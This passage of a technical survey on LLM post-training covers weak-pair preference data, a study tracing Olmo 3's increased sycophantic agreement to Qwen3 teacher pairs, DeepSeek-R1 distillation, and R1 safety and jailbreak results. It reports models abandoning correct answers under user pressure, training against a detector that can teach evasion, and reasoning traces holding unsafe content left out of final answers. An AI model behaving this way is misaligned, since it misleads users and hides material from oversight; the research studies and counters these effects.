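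A smaller mix of seven writers, labelled by size, helps to separate the two. It did little better than single pairs, with gains between 0.11 and 1.21 points. But each model in that mix wrote only chosen or only rejected answers, so its style could still reveal the label. In the nine-writer mix, the middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected answers, which may matter more than the number of models.

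### Why the results differ

Curci's group did not repeat Geng's main experiment, which trained an 8B student on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Most of the students in Curci's experiments had already finished post-training and had less room to improve. The original data raised Mistral 7B by only half a point, so a single pair could hardly have shown a large gain there. Limited room for improvement doesn't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which gained 4.80 points from the original data.

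Some of the rejected answers may have been too good for that student. It scored 51.9 on GSM8K, while OLMo 2 1B Instruct scored 67.5 and Gemma 2 9B scored 79.5. One of these two models wrote the rejected answers in each of the three pairs that lowered the student's average. Training therefore pushed the student away from answers better than its own, as it did when Geng's group paired Qwen 72B with Qwen 14B. On this reading, the three losses fit Geng's account as well as Curci's. The small gains from the two Qwen3 pairs are harder to explain this way.

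For Olmo 3, Ai2 used one of the same pairs, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, also with the models' separate reasoning switched off. The pair raised a 7B student by 5.7 points, more than OLMo 2's preference data from many models did. The same pair raised Curci's 1B student by 0.67 points. A flaw in the pair can't explain so large a difference, so the cause must be the student, the prompts, the training settings or the tests. Student size may matter, since a larger student may be better able to learn what makes an answer good, but none of these studies varied size alone.

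The choice of tests also matters. Olmo 3's gain came largely from mathematics and AlpacaEval 2, which Curci's group didn't use. On IFEval, the Qwen3 pair lowered Olmo 3's score from 83.2 to 78.6, while OLMo 2's data raised it to 84.5. Curci's student models also made some of their largest gains on IFEval when many models had written the answers. A single pair of models may therefore be a poor source of data for teaching exact instruction-following, although Geng's best Qwen pairs raised Tülu's IFEval score from 71.3 to 78.6.

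Training settings could have widened the gap between the studies' results. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data needed lower learning rates than the original data, and that higher rates sometimes left a model worse than it was before DPO. They therefore extended their search to lower rates, but not in all their early runs. Geng's group tuned the learning rate and the amount of data separately for each set of weak pairs.

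Neither group compared one pair of writers with many while keeping the judge and the quality gap the same. So it isn't clear how much of the original data's advantage in Curci's tests came from the variety of its writers and how much came from the judge.

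## Olmo 3: how the choice of data-generating models made a chat model more sycophantic

Ai2 chose Olmo 3's preference data mainly by its effect on test scores, and none of those tests measured whether the model stands by a correct answer when a user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia measured this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026. They found that DPO had made the model much more likely to give in, and traced most of the change to the pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one.

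### Measuring sycophantic agreement

The study deals only with sycophancy as excessive agreement, not as flattery. In each conversation, a user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU and the model answers correctly. The user then objects, and the model has to reply with a single letter. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these conversations in which the second answer is wrong.

The researchers used 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." They tried each objection on the same 1,000 questions and averaged the results. To compare models fairly, they used only questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly at first, and 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions qualified. Most were simple factual questions.

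| Olmo 3 7B after | 11 objections that name no other answer | 6 objections that name a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| RLVR (final model) | 33.0% | 94.5% |

DPO multiplied the main rate by two and a half, and RLVR hardly changed it. That rate is an average over objections whose effects varied widely. The most effective objection changed 65% of the SFT model's answers and 92% of the DPO model's, while the least effective never changed either model's answer.

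The last column comes from an additional test with six objections that suggest a specific wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" DPO weakened the model's resistance to vague doubts, but the SFT model already accepted such suggestions nearly every time, which left almost no room for an increase. Blank and colleagues kept these objections out of their main measure.

### Tracing the increase to the teachers

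Olmo 3's preference data has three parts: about 125,000 pairs written by Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. The researchers retrained the SFT model on each of the two large parts separately. The GPT-4.1-judged pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 21.1%, compared with 31.6% for the full dataset. The Qwen pairs gave a higher rate than the full dataset, reported as 38.1% in the detailed results and 35% in the main text.

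The two Qwen teachers behave very differently when challenged. Qwen3 32B gave way in 13.6% of conversations and Qwen3 0.6B in only 0.6%. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts, and trained 15 more students on different pairs of teachers. They trained on six of the pairs with the labels both ways round:

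| Larger and smaller teacher | Teachers' own rates | Student's rate, larger teacher chosen | Student's rate, smaller teacher chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B and 0.6B | 5.3% and 0.6% | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 6.7% and 0.6% | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 14B and 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% and 24.2% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
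| OLMo 2 32B and 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% | 17.9% |

The first row shows the reversed-label test. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, but swapping the labels lowered the student's rate from 38.1% (or 35%) to 0.6%, well below its starting rate of 12.5%. However, reversing the labels is not a good fix, because it also taught the student to write like a much weaker model. Its MMLU accuracy was 39.3%, against 57.7% with the original labels, and a fifth of its answers contained no readable answer letter.

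The student in the first row also became nearly three times as sycophantic as the teacher whose answers it learned to prefer, which simple imitation can't explain. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student learned to prefer the answers of a model that gave way 27.1% of the time, but it ended up giving way only 11.9% of the time, slightly less than when it started, because the rejected model gave way even more often.

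### The log-ratio rule

The DPO loss suggests why the difference between the teachers should matter. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Someone sees two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt and knows how likely each model is to write each answer. The probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is then

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

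DPO estimates the same probability as $\sigma(\beta(\rho_1 - \rho_2))$, where $\rho$ is again an answer's log-ratio between the model in training and its frozen copy. The loss is therefore lowest when $\beta\rho$ equals $\log (p_C/p_R)$ for every answer, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO rewards an answer according to how much more likely the chosen teacher is to write it than the rejected teacher is.

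Blank and colleagues then treated giving way as such an answer. If the teachers give way at rates $s_C$ and $s_R$, the reward for giving way is roughly $\log(s_C/s_R)$. Qwen3 32B's rate is 22.5 times Qwen3 0.6B's, so the reward is about 3.1 with the original labels and −3.1 with the labels reversed. The approximation assumes that a student learning to favour one teacher's ordinary answers will also pick up how that teacher responds to objections. This is uncertain because the training data contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer.

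Across the teacher pairs, this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The judged half of the data also fitted the pattern when the researchers averaged its writers' rates, weighted by how often each writer's answer was chosen or rejected. A judge that picks good answers will often pick those of large models, which tend to be more sycophantic, so the rate still rises. But a pool of writers rarely produces as extreme a ratio as the two Qwen models.

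The rule is less reliable for teachers with similar rates. Qwen3 14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers doubled its rate, and training it to prefer the 4B model's answers halved it. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B had almost equal rates (26.3% and 24.2%), but preferring the 3B model's answers raised the student's rate to 21.9%. Six of the runs involved Qwen3 0.6B, whose very low rate produces the extreme ratios. Without those six runs, the same calculation on the published rates gives an $R^2$ of only about 0.2.

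Teacher size is another possible explanation, because the larger teacher was usually also the more sycophantic one. In the OLMo 2 pair, the smaller model was more sycophantic, and the student's rate followed the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. The Qwen3 14B and 4B pair supports the opposite conclusion. The evidence that the choice of teachers caused the increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

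### The same effect in Tülu 3 and with other losses

Tülu 3 8B has a different base model from Olmo 3, and a judge selected its preference pairs from the answers of a large pool of models. Its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. The researchers then kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%, and DPO on Olmo 3's whole preference set raised it to 28.6%.

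When the objection named a wrong answer, however, training on the new Qwen pairs lowered the rate at which Tülu's SFT model gave way, from 71.4% to 59.7%. The teachers' own rates may explain this. Qwen3 32B gave way to such objections 54.0% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 59.1%, so training the student to prefer the larger model's responses would not push it to accept more suggestions. Whether a pair of teachers makes a student more sycophantic can therefore depend on how the user objects.

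DPO is not the only loss with this effect. The group retrained Olmo 3's SFT model on the full preference set with six other methods, all of which push the model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones:

| Method | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers only | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
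| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The APO-Down figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second replies contained no readable letter, and IPO had the same problem in 27% of replies. The other four methods still support the conclusion. Imitating the chosen answers raised the rate by almost 9 points, less than half as much as DPO did, so most of DPO's effect depended on the rejected answers.

### Why inspecting the data misses it

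A developer who read Olmo 3's preference pairs would find nothing alarming. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, where a user could dispute the model's earlier answer. The researchers searched these for phrases a user might use to correct the model, then narrowed the results with stricter patterns and a language model. They found 11 examples that involved a factual correction. In these, the user typically asked the model to add facts it had missed, and both answers complied, so none of them rewarded giving up a correct answer.

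The group next tried to find the responsible pairs through the model's internal activations. They averaged the change in activations between the SFT and DPO models on the test conversations to get a direction associated with the new behaviour. They then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most in that direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 barely helped.

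A third method selected pairs that would push a model towards the behaviour described in a written instruction. The researchers tried 12 instructions on the SFT model. One beginning "You yield to social pressure" raised the share of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6%, whereas telling the model that it was extremely sycophantic raised it by less than one percentage point. They then trained a model on only the 25,000 Qwen pairs that most favoured the social-pressure instruction. With Olmo 3's own training settings, this model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The method did work on an older preference collection, so it seems to have failed here because of how the signal is spread across the Qwen data.

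Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs supports that reading:

| Qwen pairs used for DPO | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The rate rose steadily with the number of pairs, much like the model's ability to rank chosen answers above rejected ones. About 75,000 random Qwen pairs were enough to match the official DPO model, so a filter could discard most of the dataset's 260,000 pairs without fixing the problem. According to *Olmo 3*, the two Qwen models gave unexpectedly strong gains because the difference between their answers was so consistent. That consistency also means nearly every pair can carry a little of any other difference between the two models.

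Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated part of this search at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their LLM judge labelled less than 1% of the data sycophantic, and it found more sycophancy among the rejected answers than the chosen ones. They also built a better direction for detecting sycophancy, using only the SFT model. Using it to remove 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy measurably but only slightly. Researchers had earlier shown that one model can pass traits to another through number sequences, but Ai2 had assembled this dataset for ordinary post-training.

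### The explanation from biased preferences

A more familiar explanation for sycophancy is that judges like answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference would spread from the judges to the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model endorses it with probability $p$ before preference training. Under the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, training changes that probability by

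$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, over the model's answers that agree with the false belief, and $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct it. If $p$ is 0.2, $m_1$ is 1.5 and $m_0$ is 1, agreement rises from 20% to about 27%. Agreement falls if $m_0$ is larger than $m_1$, and it stays at zero if the model never agrees with the false belief to begin with.

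The reward model learns the gap between $m_1$ and $m_0$ from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Human judges may favour the agreeing answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Meta's contractors did both for Llama 2-Chat, and *Users as Annotators* recommends the same arrangement for specialised questions.

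To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the chosen one was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

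Blank and colleagues checked whether Olmo 3's data rewards agreement in this way. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed the user's view, without telling it which answer was chosen. Users expressed a view in only about 33,000 of the 260,000 prompts.

| User's view | Pairs in which only one answer agreed | Share in which the agreeing answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
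| Impossible to verify | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

The data favours agreeing with users who are right and correcting those who are wrong. Over the whole dataset, rejected answers agreed with the user slightly more often than chosen ones (6.4% against 5.9%). A student model that learned only the preferences visible in these pairs should have become less sycophantic.

This is strong evidence against open rewards for agreement as the cause of Olmo 3's sycophancy. It doesn't refute Shapira's account of models trained on human preferences. In both explanations, preference training amplifies any reward for giving way, wherever that reward comes from. But the explanations lead to different advice. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with written rules or oversight by models. However, Qwen3 wrote the most harmful half of Olmo 3's pairs and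 no human judged them, so removing human raters does not remove the risk of sycophancy.

### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to give both teachers the same two-turn test before using their answers, and to avoid pairs in which the chosen teacher gives in far more often. Equal rates do not guarantee that the student won't become more sycophantic, as the results with the two small Llama models showed. A pair that passes this test may also teach the student less. In Curci's tests, pairs of OLMo 2 models lowered a small student's scores.

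Using a varied pool of models to write responses and a judge to rate them has better support. This method left Tülu 3 less sycophantic than before DPO, and it did less harm than the Qwen pairs in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues recommend it, and Curci's group had favoured it for test scores. Using only judged pairs would have made Olmo 3 perform worse, however, because Ai2's development model did better with both kinds of pairs than with judged pairs alone.

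Fel and colleagues found a way to keep the Qwen pairs. They computed a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates replies that give in to the user from replies that stand firm. Shifting the activations along this direction could move the model's sycophancy rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, so the direction causally affects the behaviour. During DPO they added a penalty whenever the model's preference for the chosen answer depended on this direction. The model's sycophancy stayed near its level after SFT, while its average on six benchmarks rose about as much as under ordinary DPO. Filtering the data or lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy, but lost some of those benchmark gains.

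Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, and the original detector did become somewhat less accurate. However, a newly fitted detector still identified sycophancy perfectly in the test replies. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B, which are larger than the 7B and 8B students that Blank's group had trained. Ordinary DPO raised sycophancy less in the 32B model, so the problem may be smaller at that size.

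Both groups tested only one form of sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that the ratio of two teachers' rates also predicts flattery, or agreement with a false claim in a user's first message. Developers can use the penalty only if they already know which behaviour to look for and have examples of it.

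## Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 trained into Llama and Qwen models

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, works through a problem in a long reasoning trace before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate these traces, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. It trained them with SFT alone, as university groups had done to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, but DeepSeek's models learned mathematics as well as style.

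R1 itself learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the model writes 16 attempts at each problem and how training compares them:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The method depends on some attempts succeeding, and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model succeeded often enough to improve from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students. Distillation gives a smaller model successful attempts that it might never have produced by itself.

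### How DeepSeek made 800,000 examples

| Part of the data | Source of the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, about 600,000 examples | Mostly mathematics and programming problems | An unfinished version of R1 | Programs, or DeepSeek-V3 with the known answer |
| Other tasks, about 200,000 | Partly DeepSeek-V3's SFT data | Largely reused data, with working by DeepSeek-V3 for some tasks | Human annotators |

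DeepSeek-V3 is the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base as R1. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the full set contained about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as many as the largest imitation set Gudibande's group had used. Creating the data cost about $10,000 in computing.

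In one mathematics example, the problem is to find the whole number $n$ for which a certain minimum, $S_n$, is also a whole number. In the trace, DeepSeek-R1 derives $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 17^2}$, writes that this looks too simple, and rechecks its steps. It then sets $S_n = m$ and rewrites the equation as $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The only usable factors are 1 and 289, which give $n = 12$, and R1 confirms that $12^4 + 17^2 = 145^2$. A short solution follows the trace. A student model trained on this example learns to reproduce the rechecking as well as the algebra.

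The Llama and Qwen models learned reasoning from examples that R1 produced before its last round of reinforcement learning. That round raised R1's AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6 and was the only one to use a reward model for safety.

### Gains in mathematics and science

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
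| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for the students before distillation, but results for similar models allow a rough comparison. Ai2 measured 42.5 on MATH for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, less than half the distilled version's score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from that test. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the science test GPQA for Llama 3.1 models trained on Tülu 3's SFT examples. The 8B model scored 30.0 and the 70B model 41.9, about 20 points below the distilled Llamas. The test versions and settings differed, and the distilled 70B model started from the newer Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so these figures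 show only the approximate size of the gains.

Scores improved more in mathematics than in science. The 1.5B student model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests but got barely half of Claude's score on the science test, where random guessing would get 25%. A small model can learn from traces how to work through a problem but may still lack the scientific facts it needs.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

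DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of Qwen2.5 32B for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. It then compared the result with a distilled copy of the same base:

| Training of Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
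| SFT on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is better and cheaper for small models, but that surpassing existing teachers may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation's lower cost depended on someone else having already trained the teacher. At the same computing prices, training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero cost about $284,000, not counting the base model.

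Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of the distilled models' training to show what distillation could do alone. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which other groups had made by training the distilled Qwen 7B further with reinforcement learning. AceReason averaged 52.9 over twelve tests and Skywork-OR1 averaged 51.6, compared with 42.9 for the distilled model.

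### Why copying worked this time

Unlike the 2023 imitation models, DeepSeek's student models were trained on written-out reasoning steps and checked answers. They also had far more training data and started from better base models. DeepSeek changed all of these at once, so its own results don't show which mattered, but later experiments tested some of them.

The evidence is strongest for the amount of data. Researchers at OpenThoughts, a project to build public datasets for reasoning models, ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the data recipe at a time. In each, they made 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. Collecting up to 16 answers per question and training on all of them was an effective way to enlarge the dataset, which gave much better results. Ai2 had found no such benefit from making more preference pairs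 out of the same prompts.

The project's successive models show how far the scores rose:

| Model | Approximate number of examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos 7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2 7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 |

A model without reasoning training, apparently Qwen2.5 7B Instruct itself, scored 15.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Compared with that baseline, training on 17,000 traces did not improve the score, while training on a million raised it about fourfold. The sources of the questions also changed between versions, and the last version used a different teacher, so not all of the gain is due to the number of traces.

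Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering the answers, but none helped significantly. This may be because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps. DeepSeek's model was also already a strong teacher, and checking may help more with a weaker one.

The value of written-out steps is less clear. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on three kinds of answers to the same mathematics problems: R1's full traces, only R1's short final solutions, and the model's own correct solutions. In both mathematics and programming, the full traces gave the worst results and the model's own solutions gave the best. But each set had only 2 million tokens, enough for about 330 traces of the length in DeepSeek's mathematics data. The experiment shows that a small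 number of long traces can harm a small model, but it didn't test whether hundreds of thousands would.

DeepSeek did not train an older base model, such as the 2023 LLaMA, on the same examples, so its results do not isolate the base model's contribution either. However, after training, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base specialised in mathematics, scored 5 points higher than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B on AIME 2024, while the two tied in science.

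The results may also depend on how closely the training examples matched the tests. About 78% of DeepSeek's examples were in mathematics, programming, science or logic, and DeepSeek tested the Llama and Qwen models on the first three. In 2023, training on another model's outputs had already improved accuracy when the examples closely resembled the test.

### Choosing the questions and the teacher

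OpenThoughts compared 21 sources of mathematics questions, using R1 to answer all of them. The best source, written by a language model, gave an average score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written source and 38.6 for the worst source. The choice of source mattered much more than whether a person or a model wrote the questions. Using only the best one or two sources also worked better than combining eight or sixteen for variety.

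In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) selected the problems on which the student model was least certain of its answers, then used a teacher model to generate similar problems with solutions. They repeated this as the student improved. For a fixed number of examples, this gave better results than generating the whole dataset in advance. Using a language model to select the problems took more compute and generally worked less well.

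The OpenThoughts group's most surprising finding was that models trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than models trained on R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower than R1 on the tests the group cared about. They therefore used QwQ-32B to write the 1.2 million training examples for OpenThinker3. That model averaged 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B over twelve tests.

The size of that lead depends partly on which score is used for DeepSeek's model. Guha and colleagues reported a 20.5-point advantage on GPQA Diamond, based on a score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model in their own tests. DeepSeek had reported 49.1 for the same model, which would reduce the advantage to less than 5 points. OpenThinker3 also started from a different model and was trained on more examples, so the project's controlled comparison of teachers is better evidence for QwQ-32B as a teacher.

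QwQ-32B was the better teacher, possibly because it belongs to the same family as the student, and SFT on answers in a style close to the model's own changes the model less.

### When a related teacher beats a stronger one

Koh and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with SynthSelf, a method meant to teach chat models new skills without making them forget old ones. They used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They gave a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, each question and its reference answer, and had it rewrite the answer in its own words. They discarded rewrites that changed the final result and trained the smaller models on the rest with ordinary SFT.

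To compare possible rewriters, they measured how improbable each one's text was under the student before training, which is the student's starting SFT loss. Text from models in the student's own family had the lowest loss, well below that of the reference answers. For stronger models from other families, the loss was hardly lower than for the reference answers.

| Training data for the student | New skills | Old skills |
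|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| Reference answers | 52.2 | 40.5 |
| Rewrites by Qwen2.5 7B or 14B | 56.4 | 41.7–41.8 |

These are averages over science, tool use and medicine. In medicine, training on the reference answers lowered the smallest model's score from 26.7 to 16.0, while training on the rewrites raised it to between 32.7 and 34.2. Students trained on rewrites from the smaller, related models also did better than those trained on rewrites from larger models in other families, and the rewriting took about 70% less computation.

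A closely related teacher wasn't enough by itself. The rewrites gave 6 to 9 points more on the new skills than ordinary off-policy distillation with the larger models, although that method preserved old skills about one point better. Filtering out incorrect rewrites also helped, unlike in OpenThoughts. All the students were small Qwen2.5 models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a shared model family matters for Llama.

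Results from Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, give a broader but less controlled comparison. They had three teachers answer the same 250,333 prompts from real chatbot users and trained three base models on each set. WildBench, in which GPT-4o scores answers to users' questions, gave these results:

| Student | Qwen3 8B as teacher | Qwen3 30B as teacher | Gemma 3 27B as teacher |
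|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 34.3 |

Replacing Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the teacher raised the Llama student's score by 4.4 points and the Qwen student's by only 0.3, which is consistent with Qwen learning more easily from a teacher in its own family. But the Gemma student gained 3.9 points, slightly less than Llama, so it showed no such benefit. The larger Qwen teacher was no better than the smaller one for any student, within measurement error.

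### When distillation adds nothing to SFT

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues studied distillation in the narrower sense, where a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on Tülu 3's SFT examples to serve as the teacher. They also trained smaller Llama students on the same examples, then either ended the training or continued it with the teacher's probabilities.

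With 10,000 examples, distillation improved on SFT by as much as 5 points. With all 939,000, it made no difference:

| Model trained on all 939,000 examples | Average of five tests |
|---|---|
| 70B teacher | 66.4 |
| 8B student, SFT only | 51.6 |
| 8B student, distilled on token probabilities | 51.5 |
| 8B student, trained on the teacher's written answers | 50.5 |

The researchers think the teacher had learned from the same examples, so it had little to add once the student had seen them all. When they used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the teacher instead, the student gained about 4 points even with the full dataset. Meta had trained that model on much more varied data and with human feedback.

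The first teacher still scored almost 15 points higher than its student. Much of that gap probably came from the teacher's larger base model, an advantage the student could not learn from the teacher's answers or probabilities. The second teacher was the same size as the student but had better post-training, and some of that improvement carried over.

### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

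The teacher's last stages of training can matter a great deal. In April 2026, Ichinose and colleagues had two versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct answer the same prompts, one after SFT and the other after DPO and RLVR as well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of Qwen3 8B on the answers:

| Olmo 3 teacher | Llama, WildBench | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, WildBench | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
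| After SFT | 32.6 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 35.8 |
| After DPO and RLVR | 48.0 | 41.0 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The students gained 11 to 15 points without any preference training or reinforcement learning of their own. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of RLVR, and LLM judges scored both tests. DPO had also made the same Olmo model much more sycophantic. Students that imitate the final version may become more sycophantic too, but the researchers measured only answer quality.

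They went on to look for a way to pass on more of the teacher's post-training. SFT transfers factual knowledge poorly, as the ChatGPT imitators had shown, so they tried to remove what the teacher already knew before post-training. Their method, CoDIT, gives each possible next token $v$ the score

$$s(v) = \log P_{\mathrm{post}}(v) - \log P_{\mathrm{pre}}(v)$$

where $P_{\mathrm{post}}$ is its probability under the finished teacher and $P_{\mathrm{pre}}$ its probability under the teacher's base model. Suppose the finished model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.02. Their scores are 0.18 and 2.71, so CoDIT writes the second word, which post-training made much more likely. A cutoff excludes words that the finished model considers very unlikely.

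Llama scored 48.3 on WildBench when trained on Gemma's ordinary answers and 54.1 when trained on Gemma's CoDIT answers. CoDIT answers led to higher WildBench scores than ordinary answers for all nine pairs of teacher and student. The advantage was smaller when GPT-5.5 judged answers to a sample of 300 questions, and the two Qwen students in that test scored practically the same with either kind of training answer.

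### What happened to safety

DeepSeek tested the safety of R1, which generated the distilled models' training data, but for the distilled models themselves it reported only mathematics, science and programming scores. In the safety tests, R1 answered 1,120 questions about matters such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, and GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe or a flat refusal. The testers then repeated such questions inside jailbreak prompts.

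| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with external filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from post-training. R1's better results with the filter don't carry over to the models distilled from it, because the filter is a separate system that uses DeepSeek-V3 to review suspicious conversations. Anyone who runs a distilled model has to add their own filter.

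A student model that learns to write traces like R1's could also learn to put unsafe material in them. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0 for safety when the evaluators saw only its final answers, but 35.0 when they also saw its reasoning. Some traces therefore contained unsafe material that R1 left out of its answers. Guo and colleagues attribute much of R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

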